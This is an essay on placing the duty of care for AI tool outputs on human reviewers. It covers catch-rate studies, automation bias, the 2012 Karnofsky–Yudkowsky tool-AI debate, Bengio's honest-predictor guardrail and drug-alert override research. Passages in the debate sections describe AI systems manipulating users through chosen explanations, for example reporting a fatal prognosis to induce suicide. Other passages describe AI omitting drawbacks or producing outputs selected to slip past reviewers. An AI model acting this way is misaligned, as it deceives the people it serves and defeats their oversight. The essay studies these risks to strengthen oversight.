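# Placing the Duty of Care for AI Tool Outputs on Human Operators

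## What it means to leave the consequences to a human check

Many AI systems produce information, advice or plans but take no action themselves. They are usually called tool AI. In a hospital, an AI assistant may draft a prescription with a drug, a dose and an interval. A doctor reads the draft, changes what looks wrong and signs it before the patient receives the drug. The doctor is the operator, whose job is to review the output and catch its errors. The doctor's review is the human check, the step at which a person can stop or correct an output before it does harm.

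The case for calling this arrangement safe goes as follows:

1. The system only produces an output.
2. A person reviews the output before anything happens.
3. That person foresees what would follow from acting on it, and refuses if the result would be bad.
4. So the system itself need not foresee consequences or give them any weight.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Lawyers use the phrase for an obligation that courts can enforce, and the EU's AI Act now requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the phrase also fits the design question of who has to think about the consequences of an AI tool's output. Under this argument, that job belongs to the operator, never the system. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that developers build even very advanced AI this way. Chatbot makers already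 commonly ask users to check the answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that such guidelines and interface messages put the burden of oversight almost entirely on users, who have almost none of the mechanisms they need for it.

An engineer can guarantee that a system only produces outputs and that nothing happens until a person approves them, but nobody can guarantee that the person will foresee the consequences. That is a prediction about human behaviour, measured by the catch rate, the share of the system's harmful errors that the human check stops. A system that ignores consequences does little harm if the catch rate is near 100%, but at 30%, most of its harmful errors reach the patient with a doctor's signature on them.

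Human reviewers do catch many errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes often revise medication dosages. *For the record*, a review of voice tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested a situation very close to the dosage example. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and wrote down a dose of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the AI's dose, which the researchers had made dangerous for two of the six patients.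 The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous doses, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

Primary care doctors did much worse in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. The catch rate was roughly a quarter to a third, and 75% of the doctors rated the drafts safe.

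The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Still, the intensive-care doctors had formed their own view before they saw the AI's recommendation, the errors they saw were extreme doses, and nobody hurried them. The primary care doctors, by contrast, started from a finished, fluent reply.

### What the operator needs

The prediction about the operator can come true only if the operator has time, competence, information that does not come from the system, attention, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for a check that lacks these conditions, where somebody is formally in charge but has no practical capacity to judge independently.

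Time and competence are the easiest to test. A check has too little time if a competent reviewer needs longer than the window for a decision, and records of both times are enough to establish this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of AI in software, uses the number of planted faults a reviewer catches without AI as its indicator of competence. The test needs repeating because competence can fade with use of the system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis.

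Independent information is harder to supply, and *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that supplying it defeats the purpose of using the tool. When a tool does a narrow technical job, a person can judge whether the result makes sense in a wider context. But a general-purpose system that analyses a police case file does the reviewer's own thinking, and to find an error the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out separately. On this view, an organisation must trade saved labour against a real check.

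That seems right for some errors and too strong for others. Nobody knows the best dose of fluids for a given patient with sepsis, yet the doctors in the simulated ward recognised most of the dangerous doses. Spotting a gross error can be much easier than finding the right answer. But a summary that leaves out one witness looks complete to anyone who has not read the file. The premise is therefore safest when bad outputs look bad, and less safe when a system's remaining errors all look reasonable.

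Operators' attention varies, even within a single session. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, the agent's work sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. When such a task came right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the effect is only suggestive. More worryingly, participants who missed a defect often reported high confidence, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct it. Operators' own reports are therefore a poor way to tell whether they are paying attention.

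An operator can have all of this and still be unable to refuse. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even operators with the formal power to override a recommendation may hesitate, because it may later turn out to have been correct and they alone would have to explain the override. Operators can also have an incentive to approve, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who gains from an approval should give it.

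### Automation bias and automation complacency

Psychologists studied these failures in cockpits and control rooms long before language models. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed that research and connected two problems that earlier work had mostly treated separately. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss a problem it doesn't flag, despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, such as a doctor signing a prescription for a tenfold overdose because the assistant drafted it, and errors of omission, such as a doctor overlooking a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. It arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do on most working days.

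Their review found that both experts and novices showed complacency and automation bias. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training and instructions nor working in a team prevented automation bias. This suggests that telling a doctor to check carefully or requiring a second signature would not eliminate the bias.

Checking a reliable system less often is a sensible use of time when its failures do little harm. This complacency becomes a problem when operators carry it over to failures that are rare and serious.

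Newer evidence shows the same tendencies with AI, including in medical diagnosis, but Bengio and colleagues add that their size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. They describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Bengio and colleagues also report that procedures that make people think slowly and deliberately can counteract the influence of the first suggestion. This fits with the older finding about instructions, since such a procedure changes the task itself. The doctors in the simulated ward, for instance, had to commit to a dose before they saw the machine's.

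### Approval, supervision and warning

Researchers have studied the human check in three arrangements. Under approval, nothing happens until a person acts, as with the unsigned prescription. Under supervision, the system acts unless a person intervenes, as with a car that steers itself while the driver watches. Under warning, the person acts and the system raises alerts, as when a doctor prescribes and the software flags a drug interaction. Much of the policy literature uses other terms. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance, and so learns of harm to individuals late.

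The arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Under approval, no dose is given until the doctor signs for it, so a distracted or absent doctor does no harm through the system. Under supervision, a distracted driver lets the error continue, and the car's speed determines how long there is to react. Under warning, a doctor who ignores an alert goes ahead with their own plan, whether or not it is right.

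So evidence from one arrangement applies only partly to another. People still monitor reliable systems badly, detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement), and learn to dismiss alerts after many useless ones (alert fatigue), but the rates do not carry over. The share of drivers who brake in time is no estimate of the share of bad doses that a doctor would catch with a chart and ten minutes. It is also unsafe to use doctors' rates to estimate how often people supervising a running system would step in. Festor and colleagues asked their doctors outright whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, while a person supervising a running system has to think of that question unprompted.

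Approval has the better default, which is a real argument for tool AI. Mitchell and colleagues, who are critics of current oversight, concede something similar when they answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a returned document is much less work than keeping track of a plan while a machine executes it. A system that only returns documents leaves people with the easier of these two tasks.

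The advantage can erode without any change to the software. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains that a person at an approval gate who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, approving is easier, and the labelling experiment shows that people tend to choose the option that takes less effort. Doing nothing can also cause harm. A patient in septic shock needs some dose soon, so a doctor who distrusts the draft must write another.

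### The arithmetic of errors that get through

Even a careful operator works inside a budget of hours. The number of errors that get past the check is

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

The illustrative figures below compare a modest tool with a later one that is ten times more accurate and, because it is cheap and good, produces twenty times as much output.

| | Earlier tool | Later tool |
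|---|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Errors made | 50 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 60 |
| Review time at three minutes each | 50 hours | 1,000 hours |

Six times as many errors get through, although the tool is far better. Even if the catch rate had stayed at 80%, 20 errors would get through, and it would have to rise to 90% to bring the number back to 10. A manager who judges the check by its log of corrections would see 40 a day in both cases and conclude that nothing had changed.

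Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses the same formula and adds that real review is possible only while the number of outputs multiplied by the review time for each stays within the hours that reviewers have. With eight-hour days, the earlier tool needs about six full-time reviewers and the later one needs 125. If the hospital keeps its six reviewers, each of the later tool's outputs gets nine seconds of review.

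The fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40% is an assumption, but there is evidence for the direction. Naito cites research on patent examiners who got less time per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. Errors also become harder to catch as the AI becomes more accurate, because people miss a larger share of rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments that varied how many images contained the target. Miss rates rose as targets became scarcer, and in one study individuals missed more than half of them when only 10% of the images contained one. Pooling several people's answers did not help at that level. In the simulated ward, a third of the AI's doses were dangerous, which is probably one reason the doctors did so well.

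Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while. Naito shows that if the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by only a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity delays that point by 2.6 years. Slowing the load's growth, for example by limiting submissions per person, delays it much longer. Naito calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis, so these figures illustrate how such a system behaves and are not forecasts for any real institution.

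A fair objection to the comparison in the table is that the later tool has a lower rate of uncaught errors, 0.3% of outputs against 1% for the earlier tool. If people would otherwise have written those 20,000 documents themselves, with more mistakes, the later tool is an improvement even with a weak check. Naito answers that where errors are severe, what matters is the absolute number of failures. That answer is convincing when the extra volume is new, but much less so when the AI's outputs replace work people were already doing. A hospital does not get twenty times as many patients because prescriptions have become easier to draft, and Naito leaves diagnosis by a fixed medical staff out of the analysis for this reason. Institutions that must accept every submission are more exposed to a rise in volume. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times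 the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

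## The 2012 proposal for tool AI and the replies to it

Karnofsky proposed tool AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build powerful AI with goals friendly to people. One of his objections, which a reader reposted for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that the group assumed any advanced AI would be an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal by acting in the world. He thought tool AI was a safer option and that almost all existing software was already of this kind.

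His example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change a setting, look at another route or ignore the screen. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would advance.

He then set out the difference as two short sets of instructions that share a first step:

- A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed set of data D, and (2) summarises the calculation for the user, including A, the intermediate outcomes A would probably cause, and other actions that score well on P.
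- An agent (1) calculates the same A and (2) executes it.

In a hospital, A might be a dose and P the chance that a patient's blood pressure returns to normal. Karnofsky argued that wherever a programmer can separate the two steps, the programmer can make step 2 report the action instead of executing it. Neither step of the tool instructs the program to bring about a high value of P. The program only computes a result and displays it, so he saw no reason to expect the display to be deceptive. He did not promise that the answer would be right. A tool may misread a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong one first, and the user then has to notice the mistake.

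Step 2 requires more of the system than the usual case for a human check does. In the usual case, the system need not foresee consequences at all, whereas Karnofsky's tool has to predict them and show them to the user, who decides how much they matter. A drafting assistant that prints only a drug, a dose and an interval would fail his specification. One commenter made a similar point with a mock program that takes peace on earth as its goal and asks the user to press Enter, and two years later there are only crickets. The user approved the action, but the program's report contained nothing that could have led anyone to refuse it.

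Karnofsky also expected people to drop some of the review over time. If a tool needed more data, it could propose collecting it and explain why. Once this clearly worked as intended, people could let the tool skip specific steps of human review. That is sensible if someone has measured how often the proposals were bad and how often reviewers caught the bad ones. A long run of approvals is weaker evidence, because complacent reviewers would approve bad proposals too.

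### Yudkowsky's reply

Much of the reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) concerns the reporting step. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a few lines of code ending in a function called "report", which would break the chosen action into parts and display predictions for each, much as Google Maps does. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would write that function for a hard problem, and he called the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else "just more English". There is far too much to show, so the program needs a criterion for choosing which facts the user sees and in what words. His attempt to state one was roughly to model the user and the world, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to be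 safe because the reporting step, step 2, contained no optimisation, but under this criterion that step is a search over explanations for their effect on a person's beliefs.

The strength of this argument depends on the interface. Google Maps draws routes by the same rules for every user and does not search over anyone's beliefs. A chatbot that explains a drug dose in a paragraph selects among wordings, and if its developers trained it on people's approval, they selected for wordings that people like.

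Yudkowsky doubted that the user could always do much with a tool's report, even if it was accurate. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced system might propose a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein would cure cancer, and no human could confirm just by thinking that the protein would fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the user would be taking them on faith.

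The examples show that people cannot always check an answer by reading it, but they may be able to check it in other ways. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that some answers are easy to verify even when they are hard to find, and that people can verify a random sample of the rest with more effort. A laboratory can make the protein and see how it folds, and doctors can run a trial. A trial is also a human check, and a much stronger one than a signature, but it is slow, and an organisation that bought the tool to save time will be tempted to skip it.

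A designer might instead require the tool to offer only plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky answered with an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the disease will inevitably kill the patient soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. The answer is easy to understand, so it meets the requirement. Other criteria create other problems. A system that scores answers by how good the outcome is may state something false that leads the user to the right action, and one that scores them by the user's happiness may recommend drugs.

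The example is less general than it looks, because it works only if the program scores its own message by what the patient does after reading it. A commenter on Karnofsky's text had noticed that the prediction step could estimate the effects of either carrying out an action or displaying it. If the program estimates the effects of carrying it out, the cheapest cure may still be monstrous, but it appears on the screen as a plan that the patient can refuse. If the program estimates the effects of displaying it, the message itself does the harm, and the patient has no later chance to refuse. Human review can therefore protect people from bad plans, but it protects them poorly from messages chosen for their effect on the reviewer.

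Yudkowsky did not claim to know how much protection the check gives. He wrote that anyone who decides to build a tool of this kind should understand, at a technical level, what routing plans through a human accomplishes. He had thought about what is gained when a person "approves a suggestion" but had made little progress in stating it precisely. The catch rate gives part of the answer, for one task and one group of reviewers at a time. Karnofsky's text does not estimate it.

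### What waiting for a person costs

The two men also disagreed about whether software naturally takes the form of a tool. Karnofsky thought that practically all of it did. Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky was noticing only the programs that interact with people. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Designers leave the person out wherever human advice takes too much time or effort or adds too little.

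Branwen developed this into an argument that tool AI is unstable even if it is safe. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process with several steps can be sped up. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, making every other step instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If a doctor takes three minutes to review a prescription that software drafts in one, instantaneous drafting reduces the total only from four minutes to three. As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining time, so removing the person saves more of it.

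Branwen adds that the person may eventually make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to look for blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting errors made by the opposing team's human, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. Branwen also argues that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help.

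Chess favours this argument because everything that matters is on the board. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that a chess player can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they think few real tasks resemble chess. High speed doesn't matter for most of them, and in areas such as forecasting elections, much of the error is chance that no system can remove. An operator may also know something missing from the data, such as that a patient has stopped taking a drug. Hospitals don't compete on microseconds as trading firms do, and the pressure on them to drop the human check comes mostly from the volume of outputs.

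Karnofsky had anticipated the claim that people would build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. This may be a good answer to the problem of a reckless programmer, but it is weaker against many ordinary firms that each shorten a review step to save money, without launching anything that looks dangerous.

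Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how strong the economic incentive could be. He modelled growth from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme futures, running the model many times with varying assumptions. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do their jobs and firms can copy it at will. Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, with a median gap of 2.6 points. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, those in which the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

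Sytsma puts the resulting difference in the size of the economy in 2045 at about three times in one place, 3.6 times in another and nearly four times in a third. These ratios depend heavily on extreme runs, in some of which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. After 20 years, a steady gap of 3.8 points would make an economy only about twice as large, and the median gap about 1.7 times as large.

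The direction of the result follows largely from the model's set-up. Sytsma ties growth in Tool World to the human population but does not apply that limit to Agent World. He also assumes that the agents are safe and work as intended, which he calls unproven, and leaves out the costs of transition. The gap between the two worlds therefore shows how tempting agents are more than it shows their net benefit. To offset the gap, Tool World would need benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. The catch rate does not affect these results, because Sytsma varies whether AI replaces people, not how well they review its work.

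### Present-day versions of the proposal

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, shares Yudkowsky's worry about hidden goals but proposes a design closer to Karnofsky's. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he compares today's chatbots to actors, whom developers train first to imitate people and then to please them. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say things. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", the training data would record that the applicant said so, which is true whatever the applicant thinks. He calls the result Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions and has no goals of its own.

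In the near term, Bengio would use the predictor mainly as a guardrail. When another system, perhaps an untrustworthy agent, proposes an action, the predictor estimates whether the action would harm people. This requires a good understanding of the world but not goals. The predictor thus does the evaluation that the case for tool AI assigns to the human operator.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the idea a mathematical form. Its Predictor receives a question and a context and returns a probability. Training pushes it towards the probability that Bayesian inference gives from a prior and a fixed body of data. Developers must never reward a version of the Predictor, or choose it over another, because of what happened after people used its answers. The researchers use "honest" to mean calibrated and free of strategy,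 so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

Code around the Predictor, which they call the scaffold, decides what to release. People first name a harmful event, H. For each answer the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer, *p*₁, and if it withholds the answer, *p*₀. The guardrail then computes the rise in the logarithm of the odds,

Δ = log[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)],

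and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold, α. With α at 0.5, for instance, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2% (Δ ≈ 0.70) and release one that raised it from 50% to 60% (Δ ≈ 0.41). Whether that is the right policy depends on what H is, and the people who choose H and α have to judge it in advance.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would push the odds of H beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place:

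probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that fit the training objective about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Once C is granted, the proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. The researchers argue that they are, because a catastrophe would require many wrong estimates of harm that fit together, and nothing in training rewards that pattern. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot over 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given necessary error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, though, and the researchers concede that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

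Their guarantee covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, people who misuse accurate answers, or agents that somebody builds on top. The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is wrong for a patient in septic shock. The design leaves open who acts. A person might read each probability and decide, or the scaffold might run an agent and consult the guardrail before every step. Almost all the safety depends on the Predictor's honesty and the rules around it. People exercise their care beforehand, when they define the harm, set the thresholds and audit the scaffold. The researchers say that choosing the right harmful event is a very difficult question, which they do not resolve.

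Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, relies more on limited scope in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would forbid systems that are all three of highly autonomous, general and extremely capable, and allow systems with one of these properties or, with major efforts to manage them, two. His version of tool AI has two conditions. People must stay central to what the system does and must not delegate important decisions to it. Where the system does act alone, it needs a guarantee, which he defines as a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. One way to provide a guarantee is to prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down.

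Aguirre asks for such a number only where the machine acts alone. By his own definition the person's part needs one too, and the catch rate is the obvious candidate. The person's central place in the design does not show that their checks work. On whether people can manage such tools, he answers "a clear…maybe". He lists personalised persuasion among the threats, and it would weaken the people his first condition relies on.

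Narayanan and Kapoor also describe AI as a tool that people should control, but they put little faith in approval. If a person must review every decision, they argue, most of the benefit of automation disappears. The reviewer then turns into a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer methods from established safety engineering:

- audits before and during use
- monitoring that calls in a person when a system departs from its expected behaviour
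- automatic stops at preset limits
- access only to what the task requires
- actions that people can reverse

The duty to foresee consequences is lighter when an action is reversible, because someone can wait, see what happened and undo it. This reasoning applies better to a database change than to an injection.

This position is compatible with rapid progress in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still treat model alignment as one part of a broad set of defences in which society's resilience should be central. The position does depend on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not become much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, the worst of the reports Yudkowsky describes are unlikely to work, but a doctor could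 still sign a fluent, mistaken draft without any such persuasion.

### What an honest tool leaves undone

All of these designs rely on predicting consequences. Karnofsky's tool shows its prediction to the user, while Bengio's guardrail applies to its prediction a rule that people wrote earlier. Removing the motive to deceive changes who can be trusted to make the prediction, but somebody still has to decide which consequences matter.

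Suppose a drafting assistant with no goals reads a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms. It drafts a dose 2.2 times too large, and the child receives it if the doctor signs. Karnofsky allowed for mistakes like this, but the theorem about the Predictor does not cover them. Bengio explains why in his talk. An AI's small mistake may kill somebody, he says, but getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions, and he most wants to prevent those. The absence of goals may be worth a great deal for that purpose, while the doctor's signature is meant to stop single mistakes like the wrong dose.

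An honest tool makes the doctor's check easier to trust. A hospital that tests its doctors with planted errors learns how often they catch errors of that kind, but that rate is useful only while the tool's real errors resemble the planted ones. If a tool's outputs are not chosen with readers in mind, its errors do not depend on what readers will notice. If developers select outputs that get past readers, the remaining errors are concentrated where readers do not look, and the measured catch rate is too high.

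The 2012 proposal does not settle what goes into the tool's report. Branwen cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out the important drawback of a suggestion or present the suggestion in the most attractive light. A scheming system would do this on purpose, but an honest one might also leave out a drug's harm to the kidneys because it was asked only about blood pressure. The doctor would see the same report in both cases.

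Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's opening example, has consequences that no user can weigh. Branwen points out that routes are meant to be driven, and that when countless drivers follow the suggestions, they change the traffic the program was meant to describe. Residents of Los Angeles and other places complain that navigation apps have made driving in their area worse. Each driver may have looked at the route, judged it correctly and had no reason to reject it. Only the company that runs the map can see all the routes together, and Karnofsky's two steps don't include any approval by the company.

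## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals and the loss of attention over time

Unlike Google Maps, which gives advice when a driver asks for it, hospital prescribing software gives doctors advice unasked. For more than twenty years, researchers have studied how doctors respond to these drug-safety alerts. The alerts are far simpler than a language model, but they count as tool AI. They belong to the warning arrangement, so a doctor can ignore an alert and continue with the prescription.

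When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the drug and dose with a database of known hazards and with the patient's record, which may list other drugs, allergies and body weight. If a rule matches, an alert interrupts the doctor. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, an alert about two drugs that interact explains the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. The doctor can follow the advice or override the alert by confirming the order despite the warning. In some hospitals an override takes one click, while others require a password or a reason. According to *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), one hospital's software never let anyone override a penicillin allergy alert.

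Van der Sijs was a project leader for the prescribing software at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. Doctors there complained that it produced too many useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them.

### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, but only about one in four warnings of a serious overdose. In one study, the override rate rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the override rate for drug interaction alerts at 79.8%.

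A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert. The patient may have taken both drugs together for years, the doctor may plan to monitor the patient's blood, or the allergy on record may be wrong. To find out how often overrides are justified, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to judge a sample of them against clinical guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies. Reviewers approved 63.4% to 100% of overrides of allergy alerts and 0% to 95% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so this spread probably comes from differences in the hospitals' alert rules and in what counted as a good reason.

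*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides of drug-interaction alerts by each of the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates in its sample. The researchers judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage, and serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal.

Most overrides cause no harm. In three studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in the 2.5% study, and none of the events in the 6% study was preventable. Even low rates can produce many adverse events across a country. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014, about 5.5 million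 of them inappropriately, and that roughly 196,600 adverse drug events resulted. That is one event for about every 290 dismissals.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 1% of orders are hazardous, and that the software flags 90% of the hazardous orders and 10% of the safe ones. For 10,000 orders, the result is:

| | Hazardous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
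| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or about 8%, are true. The software correctly classifies about 90% of hazardous orders and about 90% of safe ones, but safe orders are so much more common that false alerts far outnumber true ones. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports a similar rate in practice. One alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, and the others were irrelevant or concerned problems that somebody was already handling.

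Detecting more hazards would barely increase the share of alerts that are true, which would be 9% even if the software flagged 99% of hazards. Cutting the share of safe orders it flags from 10% to 1% would increase the share of true alerts to 48%.

With the numbers in the table, a perfect doctor would override 92% of alerts. A doctor who cancelled 90 of the flagged orders at random would have the same override rate but stop only seven or eight of the hazards. A hospital that records only the override rate cannot tell these two doctors apart. For the same reason, a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, which van der Sijs and colleagues describe as a mental state caused by too many alerts, which use up time and mental energy and lead doctors to ignore important alerts along with trivial ones.

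Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. Three of the reviews reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. The researchers recommend measuring a baseline rate of appropriate responses and looking for a lasting fall from it. This takes more work than counting clicks, because somebody has to judge which responses were appropriate.

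Doctors have a sound reason to give most alerts only a glance. Pharmaceutical Press, a publisher of drug information, describes a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert. The alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, 49 of them potentially serious. If doctors spent one minute on each alert, they would spend about 95 hours for each potentially serious event prevented. A doctor with a full ward may well do more good by spending those hours on other work.

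A doctor who expects an alert to be false judges it before reading it. The expectation is correct 92% of the time, but it is just as strong for the 90 alerts that are true.

### How dismissal becomes a habit

Wang and colleagues could observe a habit forming from the start because a hospital in Singapore had built an alert that none of its doctors had seen before. The alert concerned urinary catheters rather than drugs. When a doctor opened the record of a patient who had had a catheter for a long time, a message asked whether the patient still needed it. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors received 66,049 of these alerts and dismissed 91.2% of them. They dismissed 72.5% within three seconds and 13.2% within one, hardly long enough to read anything. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds on the first exposure to 2.4 seconds on the sixtieth.

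Wang and colleagues represented each doctor's habit as a number *H* between 0 and 1, which starts at 0 and changes after every alert:

next *H* = *H* + α(*a* − *H*).

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. If α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise *H* to 0.65, and acting on the next alert lowers it only to 0.59. Doctors with a higher *H* were more likely to dismiss the next alert, even after the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists.

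The data probably overstate how careless doctors were. Answered alerts stopped appearing, but dismissed alerts came back every time a doctor opened the record, so the log counts the same cases repeatedly. A doctor who had already concluded that the patient needed the catheter had no reason to read the alert again.

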